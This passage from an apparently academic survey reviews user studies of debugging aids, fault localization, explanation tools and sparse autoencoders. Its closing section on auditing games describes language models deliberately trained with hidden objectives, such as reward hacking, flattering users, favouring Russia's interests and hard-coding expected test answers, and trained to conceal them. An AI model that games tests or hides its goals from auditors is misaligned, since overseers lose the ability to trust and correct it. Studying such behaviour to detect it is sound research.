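where $F$ and $P$ are the numbers of failing and passing tests, and $f_s$ and $p_s$ are how many of each run the line.

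For example, suppose a shop gives 10% off orders of more than ten items, but the programmer has typed 0.8 instead of 0.9:

```
1  price = quantity * unit_price
2  if quantity > 10:
3      price = price * 0.8
4  return price
```

Three tests pass: 2 items priced at 5 each, 5 items at 4, and 20 items at 0. The third runs the faulty line but still passes because 80% of 0 is 0. A fourth test, with 20 items at 5 each, fails because the result is 80 instead of 90.

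| Line | Failing tests that run it | Passing tests that run it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 |

Line 3 comes first, and it does contain the fault. But if the shop had meant to give 20% off orders of more than 20 items, the fault would be in line 2, even though the same test would fail and every score would be the same. As with feature attribution, the developer still has to know what the program is supposed to do, because the scores depend only on which lines ran in which tests.

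### Students with a ranked list

Parnin and Orso gave Tarantula's list to graduate students in software engineering courses, some of whom had worked in industry for years. In the main experiment, 24 students had 30 minutes to debug each of two Java programs. In the game Tetris (about 2,400 lines), square blocks rose when they should have rotated in place. NanoXML, a library for reading XML files (about 4,400 lines), stopped with an error on a correctly written file. Each student had the list for one program and only ordinary debugging tools for the other.

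| Average time to finish (minutes:seconds) | With the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, all who finished | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, only students who finished both programs | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| NanoXML, all who finished | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference in the middle row is statistically significant, and that row covers just ten students. Parnin and Orso concluded that the list helps experts with easier faults. But they ranked students' skill by their results in the same experiment, putting those who finished both programs in the top group. If the list helped some students finish, it also affected who counted as skilled. Measuring skill with a separate task beforehand would have avoided this. Within the top group, students with and without industrial experience did about equally well.

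The researchers then tested another ten students. Five used the original ranking. For the other five, the researchers moved the Tetris fault down from position 7 to 35 and the NanoXML fault up from 83 to 16. Neither change made a significant difference, and the students with the better NanoXML ranking were slower (18:30 against 15:12). With five people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Four of the students with the worse Tetris ranking also got around it by opening a highly ranked line in the same function as the fault.

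Recordings of students' clicks showed that most moved around the list instead of working down it. They jumped more than one position in 37% of their moves and changed direction about ten times on average. Many said they scanned the list for a line that fitted a theory they already had, or skipped lines that looked irrelevant. But students who finished neither program mostly went through the lines in order.

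Ten students clicked on the faulty line at some point, but only one of them stopped using the list there. The other nine continued for another ten minutes on average. This undermines the assumption that reaching the right line is enough, which is the basis for comparing tools by where the fault appears in their lists. Scoring an explanation tool by whether the planted cue appears on the screen may have the same problem.

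The list may have had a benefit that the times don't show. Several students without it got the Tetris blocks to work correctly by changing the rotation code, but didn't fix the real fault, a wrong setting for the square. Nobody who used the list did this. Parnin and Orso point out that the NanoXML error message included a stack trace, a record of the functions that were running when the error occurred. Students without the list already had a place to start, which could explain why the list made less difference on that task.

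### Professionals with a more accurate list

Xia, Bao and colleagues replied five years later with a larger experiment, *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful* (2016). The participants were 36 professionals with three or four years' experience each, from two Chinese outsourcing companies. They fixed 16 real bugs from four open-source Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. Each person had four bugs and about three hours.

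The researchers made up the lists instead of using a real fault localization tool. They put the fault in the top five for one group and between sixth and tenth for another. A third group had no list.

| | Fault in the top five | Fault ranked sixth to tenth | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| Average minutes per fixed bug | 11 | 16 | 26 |

The professionals also used the list differently from the students. All but one started with the first few lines, set breakpoints on them and ran the failing test. At least 18 of the 24 people with a list checked the top five lines in order, but only eight continued in order to the sixth.

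This habit probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. The faults were at positions 7 and 83 in the students' lists, beyond the point where most of the professionals stopped reading in order. Moving a fault from 83 to 16 would not help someone who stops reading after five lines. Xia and colleagues make the same argument, and add that comparing five people with five others was very unlikely to produce a significant result.

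Their set-up favoured the list in other ways. Participants without it had a failing test but no description of the bug, and far more code to search than the students had. The researchers left out bugs that seemed too easy or too difficult. They filled the rest of each list with lines picked at random from those the program had run, and a fault may stand out more among random lines than among the plausible ones a real tool would list. The statistical test treated a group's repairs as independent although each person attempted four bugs, so the result is less certain than reported. The difference is large enough that a better analysis would probably still show it.

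Parnin and Orso tested an existing method, including its poor rankings. Xia and colleagues tested how much a tool would help if it always produced an accurate list, and they acknowledge that they did not study tools whose accuracy varies from bug to bug. Similarly, if researchers studying an explanation tool show only explanations that correctly reveal the planted fault, they learn how useful a correct explanation is, but developers will benefit less from a tool that is sometimes unfaithful.

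A study's results also depend on how researchers judge a repair. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017), 12 participants, all but one of them professional developers, worked on 27 real bugs in two widely used C programs. The test that had been failing passed for 97% of their repairs, but when the researchers reviewed the code, they found only 63% correct. Most of the incorrect repairs broke something else or fixed the bug only in part. A study that relied on the failing test alone would have overcounted successes by about half. But the participants largely agreed on where each fault was and what caused it, so several professionals working independently can provide an answer key for a real fault.

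### A location or a hypothesis

A ranked list shows developers where to look but not what might be wrong there. Alaboudi and LaToza tested these two kinds of help separately. Each of their 20 developers debugged three small web programs based on questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. They had no aid for one program, two suspected locations for another, and two hypotheses about the cause for the third, with a way to test each. In each pair, the first suggestion was wrong and the second was right.

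| Aid | Programs fixed | Correct hypothesis before they could run the code | Correct hypothesis by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 | 45% | 75% |
| Two locations | 13 of 20 | 45% | 60% |
| Two hypotheses | 16 of 20 | (given) | (given) |

Locations made no significant difference to the repairs or to developers' ability to work out the cause. Alaboudi and LaToza report that hypotheses made developers six times more likely to succeed. That figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures) from a model that adjusts for the task and for developers' experience and knowledge. The raw odds were 16 to 4 with hypotheses and 11 to 9 without any aid, a ratio of about 3.3. The success rate was 80% with hypotheses and 55% without any aid.

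The comparison put locations at a disadvantage because none of the programs had more than 45 lines, so knowing the location saved little searching. It also favored hypotheses, which the researchers had taken from the correct answers on Stack Overflow. One hypothesis was that the developer had not bound the right object to a click handler, and it came with example code for doing so, which is most of the repair. No existing tool could reliably produce suggestions this good. Even so, in six of the 20 failed attempts, developers had identified the cause before they could run the code but still didn't manage to fix it.

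The results for locations are discouraging for a tool that only points to features. A high score for "Posting" is a location. A hypothesis would be that the classifier has learned to recognize message headers, and that its accuracy will fall if someone deletes them. Developers who have seen spurious correlations before may infer the hypothesis from the score, but others may not. Researchers can test this by giving one group a written hypothesis instead of the chart. If that group does much better, the chart is leaving out something developers need.

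Whyline, a debugging tool by Ko and Myers, lets developers start from their own question. They click on part of a program's output, choose a question such as "why is this rectangle blue?" and see the code responsible. Parnin and Orso cite an experiment in which 20 people investigated two real bugs in a 150,000-line program. Those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with an ordinary debugger.

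### Warnings without a failure

Fault localization starts after someone has noticed a failure. Defect prediction is meant to find faults earlier, using a model that estimates from past bugs which files or lines are likely to be faulty. Developers warned by such a model have no wrong output to investigate and may reasonably doubt that there is a fault.

Lewis and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, deployed a prediction algorithm at Google that flagged risky files during code review. They found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour. The flags didn't suggest what to change, and Lewis and colleagues concluded that developers need to see an obvious reason for a warning and something they can do about it. The study compared behaviour before and after deployment, so other changes at the company could have affected the result, but it measured what developers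 did in their normal work, which few studies do.

A counterfactual explanation comes closer to suggesting an action, because it shows a small change to the code that would reverse the model's prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021), Cito and colleagues showed such explanations to three engineers at Facebook, who found most of them useful and could usually tell true warnings from false ones. But nobody judged the same warnings without explanations, and the three experts may have been able to tell them apart from the code alone.

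In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek and colleagues (2024) tested a more complete tool under realistic conditions. It ran in the code editor, warned of vulnerabilities, explained them in words and suggested repairs. Seventeen developers at Microsoft used it on their own projects, where it scanned more than 1.7 million lines of code and produced 170 warnings and 50 suggested repairs. The detection model had done well on benchmarks of past vulnerabilities, but it raised too many false alarms for everyday use, and many of the repairs did not fit the developers' code. Better explanations would not have solved either problem. Because the developers knew their own code, they could recognize false alarms that an outsider might have accepted. However, testing on real projects meant that nobody knew how many vulnerabilities the tool had missed.

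### The same features as a chart and in words

*Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users* (Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment that tested whether the form of an explanation matters. The 120 participants, recruited online, were regular spreadsheet users rather than developers. They saw a real spreadsheet with three faulty formulas, all highlighted by a prediction tool. One group saw only a suspiciousness score for each formula. Two groups saw the three features that LIME had found most important for the prediction, one as a bar chart and the other as prewritten sentences, such as a warning that the formula might lack references to cells above it or to its left. The last group saw an explanation that the researchers had written for each specific fault.

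Participants described what they thought was wrong with each formula, and two researchers scored the answers from 0 to 2 without knowing what each participant had seen.

| Participants saw | Average mark for understanding | SUS score |
|---|---|---|
| Suspiciousness score only | 1.40 | 67.3 |
| LIME features as a chart | 1.12 | 68.0 |
| LIME features in sentences | 1.58 | 79.5 |
| Explanation written for the fault | 1.83 | 82.3 |

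People who saw the chart did worse on average than those who saw no reasons, though this difference was not statistically significant. Some who saw the chart misread the bars. For the most complicated fault, people who saw the sentences did significantly better than people who saw the chart, although both showed the same three features. Developers who read such charts every day might not have this problem.

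Ratings alone would not have revealed this. People with the chart reported about as much trust as people with the sentences did, and they rated the tool's usability about the same as people with only the score did. Mukhtar and colleagues suggest that numbers may have looked trustworthy even to people who couldn't interpret them, much as AI students overrated a display of numbers in the robot experiment by Ehsan and colleagues.

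The high marks for the handwritten explanations mean less than they seem to, because those explanations stated the fault and participants only had to put it in their own words. Every highlighted formula was faulty, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people reject a false alarm, or whether a convincing explanation would lead them to change a correct formula.

### Highlighted words in security fixes

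People who know the subject can rate highlighting well even when it doesn't improve decisions. In *Can Highlighting Help GitHub Maintainers Track Security Fixes?*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied the task of finding the code change that fixed a publicly reported vulnerability, which security staff do by hand. A language model ranked the candidate changes, and the researchers highlighted words in them using two methods, LIME and TfIdf-Highlight. TfIdf-Highlight marks distinctive words that appear in both the vulnerability report and the code change, without using the ranking model.

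In the easier of two experiments, two people chose between two code changes for each of 100 vulnerabilities, without knowing which method had produced the highlights. They rated TfIdf-Highlight as more helpful than LIME (2.40 against 2.08 out of 3), but chose correctly about as often with either method (92% with TfIdf-Highlight and 93% with LIME). In the harder experiment, three people chose among four changes, sometimes with no highlights, and were less accurate with highlights than without.

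The three said they first looked for names that appeared in both texts, and highlights could help with that. When matching names weren't enough, they had to work out whether the new code removed the weakness described in the report, and highlighted words did not help. The three, a doctoral student and two undergraduates, had also co-written the paper, so their results are weak evidence about professional maintainers. But they had reason to hope their own tool worked, which makes the lack of improvement more believable.

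TfIdf-Highlight also beat LIME on one test of faithfulness. The model's ranking changed less when the researchers kept only the words TfIdf-Highlight had chosen than when they kept only LIME's. A method that ignores the model can therefore do well both on a standard faithfulness measure and in user ratings.

### Explanations that refer to the developer's own code

Static analysis tools scan code for vulnerabilities using fixed rules, and developers often dismiss the warnings because they don't understand them. SAFE, a plugin for a popular code editor, uses a language model to explain each warning. Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) report two user studies of SAFE in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings*.

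In the earlier experiment, 20 students and professionals looked at screenshots and judged whether warnings were real, using both a prototype and an ordinary analysis tool. They rated the prototype's explanations higher (4.24 against 3.45 on a six-point scale), and 13 of the 20 preferred it, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the tools, whichever they used first. Those who started with the prototype were right 52% of the time with it and 56% with the ordinary tool. Those who started with the ordinary tool were right 30% of the time with the prototype and 24% with the ordinary tool.

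The researchers then redesigned SAFE. The old version gave the language model the warning and a short extract of code. The new one requires the model to look up the rule behind the warning and read the relevant code before writing, so that it can refer to the developer's own variables and functions. The researchers also changed the display to show a one-sentence summary at the top, further detail on request, and a step-by-step view of how unsafe data reaches the vulnerable line.

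The main experiment compared the two versions. Its 24 participants included ten software developers, and 14 of the 24 had never used a static analysis tool. Everyone used both versions, in varying order, with 15 minutes and five warnings for each. The warnings came from an unpublished web application, which was unlikely to be in the language models' training data. Half of the ten warnings were false alarms, so participants could not do well by accepting or dismissing everything.

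| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| SUS score | 77.3 | 85.0 |
| Correct verdicts on warnings | 46% | 53% |
| Minutes per warning | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Correct repairs proposed | 19% | 41% |

Only the difference in usability was statistically significant. The odds of a better repair were 2.6 times as high with the new version, but the 95% interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, so the true effect could be very large or nonexistent. The repair result is still promising, and it fits the participants' ratings, which improved most on whether the tool gave clear next steps.

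Johnson and colleagues rightly call the result for verdicts uninformative. Participants got through only 124 of the 240 warnings in the time allowed, usually two or three per version. The share of correct verdicts differed more between the sets of warnings (41% against 64%) than between the versions. If "unsure" verdicts are left out instead of being counted as wrong, the versions score 56% and 63%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The experiment also had no group that saw bare warnings, so it can't show whether either version is better than no explanation.

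Trust in the tool's assessment hardly changed, which surprised the researchers because they had designed the new version partly to increase it. In the interviews, participants said that links to the code helped them find and understand a problem, but that their trust in a verdict came from reading the code themselves. It seems good that trust didn't rise, because half of the warnings were wrong and more trust in them would have done harm. In 20 of the 24 interviews, participants wanted the tool to find and explain problems and the developer to make the final judgement.

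The researchers worry most that they changed many things at once. The better ratings and repairs could be due to the model's access to the code, the shorter text, the new layout or some combination. To separate these, they would need to test the old display with the new explanations and the new display with the old ones, which would take roughly twice as many participants or sessions. Participants' answers suggested that the layout mattered more, but the researchers asked about this in only 13 of the 24 sessions, and people are poor judges of what caused their own performance. Many evaluations of explanation tools have the same problem, since the tools' makers tend to test a new method and a new interface together and credit the method.

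### Familiar failures

Experienced staff may not need an explanation if they have seen the problem before. At Westermo, a Swedish maker of network equipment, staff search the logs of nightly automatic tests to find out why some failed. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a system built to read the logs and report a likely cause, with evidence and next steps. One version used a single AI agent, and the other divided the work among several. Six practitioners rated reports on two real failures, then discussed them as a group.

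They said the reports were of little use for simple or familiar failures but could help with unfamiliar ones or help less experienced colleagues. They particularly valued the log entries quoted as evidence, which gave them a place to start even when they rejected the proposed cause. They worried that a plausible but wrong report could bias their investigation long after they had put the report aside. One said that if a report described part of a log as normal, "you might not even think about looking there".

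This matches the idea that developers who know the system can find the fault without the tool, but it is only what six people expected. The researchers didn't time them or compare them with less experienced staff. The ratings are also weak evidence of quality. The single agent's report seemed more useful for one failure, and the other version's report seemed more useful for the second. Since the researchers had not established the true causes, a higher rating doesn't mean a report was right.

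In Parnin and Orso's study, the most successful students appeared to benefit most from the ranked list. That could still be consistent with the comments, because debugging skill is different from familiarity with a particular failure. A skilled developer facing an unfamiliar fault may get more out of a hint than a beginner would, while someone who dealt with the same fault last month needs no hint. Researchers can separate the effects of skill and familiarity by measuring debugging skill beforehand and asking, for each fault, whether participants have seen anything like it before.

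### Ratings and decisions compared

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Ratings or comments | Decision result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parnin and Orso | 34 graduate students | Ranked list or ordinary tools; original or altered ranking | The list gave them a starting point | No clear overall gain; ten students who finished both programs were faster on the easier one |
| Xia and colleagues | 36 professionals | Accurate list, less accurate list or no list | 9 of 12 found the less accurate list helpful | 98%, 94% and 77% of bugs fixed |
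| Alaboudi and LaToza | 20 developers on a graduate course | Locations, hypotheses or no aid | Some wanted more than a line number | 13, 16 and 11 of 20 programs fixed |
| Lewis and colleagues | Developers across Google | Before and after risky files were flagged | Developers needed clear reasons and something to do | No identifiable change in behaviour |
| Cito and colleagues | 3 engineers at Facebook | None | Most explanations useful | Usually recognized false warnings, with nothing to compare |
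| Steenhoek and colleagues | 17 developers at Microsoft | None | Promising, but too many false alarms | No known answers to score against |
| Mukhtar and colleagues | 120 spreadsheet users | Score only, chart, sentences or handwritten explanation | Chart and sentences trusted about equally | Faults described best with handwritten explanations and worst with the chart; no repairs tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 of the authors | Two kinds of highlighting or none | TfIdf-Highlight more helpful than LIME | Less accurate with highlighting than without |
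| Johnson and colleagues, prototype | 20 students and professionals | Prototype or ordinary analysis tool | Prototype rated higher | No significant difference in verdicts |
| Johnson and colleagues, redesign | 24 people, 10 of them developers | New version or old version | Usability up, trust unchanged | Verdicts inconclusive; better repairs, but possibly by chance |
| Jansson and colleagues | 6 practitioners at one company | Single agent or several agents | Mixed; less need for help with familiar failures | Not measured |

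## Testing tools that show features inside a neural network

An internal feature is harder to use than a suspicious line of code or a highlighted word, which a developer can read without help. The feature exists only as a pattern of numbers in the network, so a tool has to find the pattern, someone has to work out what it stands for, and the developer has to decide whether it affects the model's output. If any of these steps fails, a developer can read the display correctly and still be wrong about the model.

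### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text it processes. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns from a large collection.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. One layer of the model produces 768 activations per token. The autoencoder feeds these into a wider layer of 6,144 units, only eight of which can be active for each token, and then tries to rebuild the 768 activations from those eight. This limit encourages each unit to stand for one specific thing.

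If $x$ is the list of activations, the encoder computes the strength $f$ of every unit, and the decoder computes the rebuilt list $\hat x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The autoencoder learns the weights $W$ and the biases $b$ in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A common form of the training loss is

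$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term grows when the rebuilt list is inaccurate, and the second grows when many units are strongly active. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Kerrigan and colleagues fixed the number of active units at eight, so they had to minimize only the error.

Here is a tiny invented example with two activations, $x = (2.0,\ 0.3)$, and three units:

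| Unit | Encoder calculation | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 2.0 + 0 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 × 2.0 + 1 × 0.3 − 0.5 = −2.2 | 0 |

Only unit 1 is active. If its decoder weights are (1.2, 0.2) and the decoder biases are 0, the rebuilt list is 1.5 × (1.2, 0.2) = (1.8, 0.3). The squared error is 0.04. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the second term adds 0.15, so the loss is 0.19.

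This calculation doesn't give unit 1 a meaning. To find one, researchers run many texts through the model and collect the passages that activate the unit. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which suggests the label "mathematics". Another responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve", so its label should be "typos". An autoencoder for a language model typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 units, too many for people to label, so researchers usually have another language model write the labels.

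### The unit, the label and the effect

Each of the three can be wrong while the other two look fine:

| What is wrong | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The unit | It responds to part of a concept, with arbitrary exceptions | Compare it with similar units |
| The label | It describes the strongest examples but not the weaker ones | Read examples of every strength, and try new text |
| The supposed effect | The unit is active when the model makes an error but does not contribute to it | Switch the unit off and see whether the output changes |

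One of the experts who tested DECODE found a unit that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a separate unit. The "state" unit's label was accurate, and the expert noticed the gap in the first unit only by reading both units' examples side by side, so a developer who looked up one unit at a time would have missed it.

A label can also be too narrow. In the news classifier, the examples that activated one unit most strongly were all about the Space Shuttle, but the unit also responded more weakly to the verb "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space. Someone who knew the unit only by the label "spacecraft" might wonder why it was active there and look for a fault in the wrong place.

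The effect is the easiest to get wrong, because many displays show only what occurs together. Suppose a unit for company names is active in most of the Sci/Tech articles that the classifier files under Business. The names may have caused the errors, or they may be common in articles that the model misclassifies for some other reason. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings show correlation, not cause.

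### What automatic label scores measure

Since nobody can check every label by hand, researchers also have language models score them. In one method, called fuzzing, researchers mark words in a set of passages, and only in some passages are these the words that activated the unit. A language model reads the label and judges which passages have the right words marked. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5.

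In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score means that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had applied the same kind of check to attribution maps in 2018. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to near chance.

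A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same word into a similar pattern each time, so an autoencoder can find a unit that responds to a single word, such as *Paris*. The label "the word *Paris*" would then be accurate and score well. In the trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. This did not happen in the random copies, but the scores did not reflect the difference.

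The result has exceptions. Scores were lower for random copies of the smaller models, and earlier research on one-layer models had found that scores distinguished trained networks from random ones quite well. Heap and colleagues still consider the scores useful but insufficient, and recommend always comparing against a random network. Even a perfect score would show only that a label fits its unit, not that the unit affects the output or that a developer who sees it will make a better decision.

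### User studies with experts and beginners

SAEfarer, Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, ranks units by how the model classifies the articles that activate them. For example, a user can ask for the units most closely linked to Sci/Tech articles that the model misclassifies as Business. In the pilot, five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders completed a tutorial, explored the news classifier for 30 minutes and filled in the System Usability Scale (SUS). The average score was 79, with a 95% interval from about 70 to 88, so people with this background probably find the tool easier to use than most software.

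The pilot also exposed problems that the makers could fix. Participants saw only a few words around each activation, and when a unit had a high error rate, they sometimes could not tell whether the model or the article's official label was wrong. But the researchers had planted no fault and did not score anyone's conclusions, so they could not tell whether participants understood the classifier correctly, or whether a plain list of misclassified articles would have taught them as much. Some participants doubted the autoencoder itself, which newcomers might not think to do, and one thought the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs".

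The evaluation of DECODE scored its participants. DECODE helps researchers sort units into five categories: well explained, label missing a surface pattern, label missing the context, no clear pattern, and one concept split arbitrarily between units. Three experts used it on an autoencoder with 16,384 units. Each made 138 to 168 judgements by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended these to the remaining units.

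Kim and colleagues compared the results with reference answers for 233 units. They scored each of the five categories from 0 to 1, with missed units and wrong assignments both lowering the score, and averaged the five scores. This measure, macro-F1, gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

| Who assigned the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic label scores and similarity thresholds, with no expert | 0.36 |
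| One expert, extended by the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

Each expert barely beat the automatic rule but made different mistakes from it. The experts recognized between 67% and 87% of the units that had no clear pattern, while the rule recognized 10% and wrongly rated most of the rest as well explained. A developer relying on automatic scores would have trusted many meaningless units. The experts' judgements scored between 0.60 and 0.65, but when the classifier extended those judgements, its results scored below 0.30.

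The combined score is less impressive than it looks. The 233 reference units were exactly those that at least one expert had judged by hand, so combining the experts replaced all the classifiers' predictions with human judgements. For the other 16,151 units, most categories would still come from the classifiers. One of the paper's authors also decided the reference answers, after consulting a language model, so the score measures agreement with someone who helped build the tool.

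The study could show that experts notice failures that automatic scores miss, but not whether DECODE helped them, because no expert did the task without it. Spreadsheets would have been a natural comparison, since one expert had previously used them for similar work. No one used the sorted units to find a fault in the language model.

The order in which experts looked at the evidence may also have mattered. One expert read the proposed labels before the example texts and later changed three verdicts to "well explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick close to the first idea one meets. But in one case the expert had found that phrases such as "citation omitted" did fit the label "missing", so that change may have been right.

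PatchLens is meant for beginners and uses different techniques. Its logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the words they come closest to, so users can see how a prediction changes from layer to layer. Users can also copy an activation from one prompt to another, a technique called activation patching. For example, "The Colosseum is in the city of" normally leads to "Rome". After a user copies in one activation from the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris". This shows that the activation carried information the answer depended on, at least for that pair of prompts.

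In *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 61 people with no formal background in AI used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a 13-question test | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Own rating of understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Mental demand, median from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
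| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The test result is inconclusive. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, and the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.20 answers. The interval makes a large advantage for PatchLens unlikely, but PatchLens users may have learned considerably less. One test question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial had not taught. Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not indicate a disadvantage.

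The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote their own prompts, often by putting new content into a question from the tutorial. After seeing a prompt about a favourite colour that the user had supposedly mentioned earlier, one person tried one about a favourite pet. This is encouraging because much of debugging is thinking up tests. But the tutorial supplied the form of the question, which a developer facing an unknown fault would have to work out alone. The study had no unknown fault to find and no practitioners, so it can't show whether the tool would help anyone debug a model.

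### Marking bad concepts and testing the repair

A concept bottleneck model has readable features built in. It first scores an image on a set of concepts, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then computes its answer from those scores alone. A developer can remove a concept and test the effect on the model, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

The six sessions with graduate students in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* used two data sets in which the background was a misleading cue to the animal. One showed water birds mostly on water and land birds mostly on land, and the other showed cats and dogs in indoor or outdoor scenes. Students marked concepts that had nothing to do with the animal. The researchers removed those concepts and retrained the models, either normally or with CBDebug, which gives more weight to training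 images that go against the misleading pattern and alters some of the others.

The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of animal and background where it is lowest. PIP-Net shows its concepts as image patches, while Post-hoc CBM describes them in words.

| Worst-group accuracy | Original | Marked concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
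|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, PIP-Net | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Cats and dogs, PIP-Net | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Birds, Post-hoc CBM | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Cats and dogs, Post-hoc CBM | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Ratings could easily have hidden the failures in the second column, but the test images revealed them regardless of what the students thought of the explanations. A student who had removed "beach" and "lake" from a bird classifier would have had good reason to feel satisfied. Yet the Post-hoc CBM models became less accurate on their worst group, because they had relied so heavily on backgrounds that little else was left. Ordinary retraining helped the bird model somewhat, but the model then picked up "water" and "bamboo" as new cues.

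The study is still better evidence for the retraining method than for the explanations. The researchers told students about shortcut learning, gave the example of a wolf classifier that relied on snow, and instructed them to mark such cues. The students were therefore confirming a known kind of fault. No group marked concepts at random or worked without the explanations. When GPT-3.5, an old language model, marked the word-based concepts, CBDebug raised the bird model's worst-group accuracy to 58.3%, compared with 51.9% with the students' marks. The results varied too much to show that the language model was better, but the task clearly did not require a developer's experience. Pairs of students working on the same Post-hoc CBM agreed only about half the time, but the repairs still worked on average.

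### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and others try to discover it. The game is a planted-fault task in which the fault is a tendency in the model's behaviour, and the first group usually also trains the model to conceal it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game with human teams. The model had learned reward hacking, which means doing whatever earns a high score in training instead of what its developers want. Three of the four teams detected the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

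This shows that people can find a hidden objective, but four results are too few to show which tool made the difference. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 95%. Even if the team that failed had been the only one without a particular tool, that could easily be chance. If exactly one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. Teams also differ in skill and can combine methods. Marks and colleagues, for instance, introduced a technique that doesn't require access to the model's internals, in which an auditor prompts the model to write the user's next message and looks for clues in it.

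To isolate a tool's contribution, researchers would have to assign it to teams at random. Each team counts as one result, however many people are in it, so the invented comparison that needed 116 developers would need 116 teams. Nobody could take part twice, because they would already know the answer.

### AI agents in place of auditors

Researchers can repeat the test with an AI agent as often as they like, because the agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour per run.

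The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which gave the model many varied text openings to complete. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on any type of model, though they did help with one model that was hostile to AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that did not examine the model's internals.

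Sheshadri and colleagues call the underlying problem a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can display the right evidence without helping the agent using it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder displayed a good clue, a unit for the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, the students in Parnin and Orso's experiment had clicked on the faulty line and moved on. Some tools also distracted agents from asking questions that would have worked.

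The tools' effect depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behaviour. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker concealment training. On models with stronger concealment training, the same tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. An auditing game with a single model could therefore have led researchers to conclude either that the tools help or that they hurt.

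These results are direct evidence about the intended user when a company has agents audit its models, but only a guide to how human developers would do. A person might notice a clue that the agent ignored, or stop reading long before getting through as much output.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

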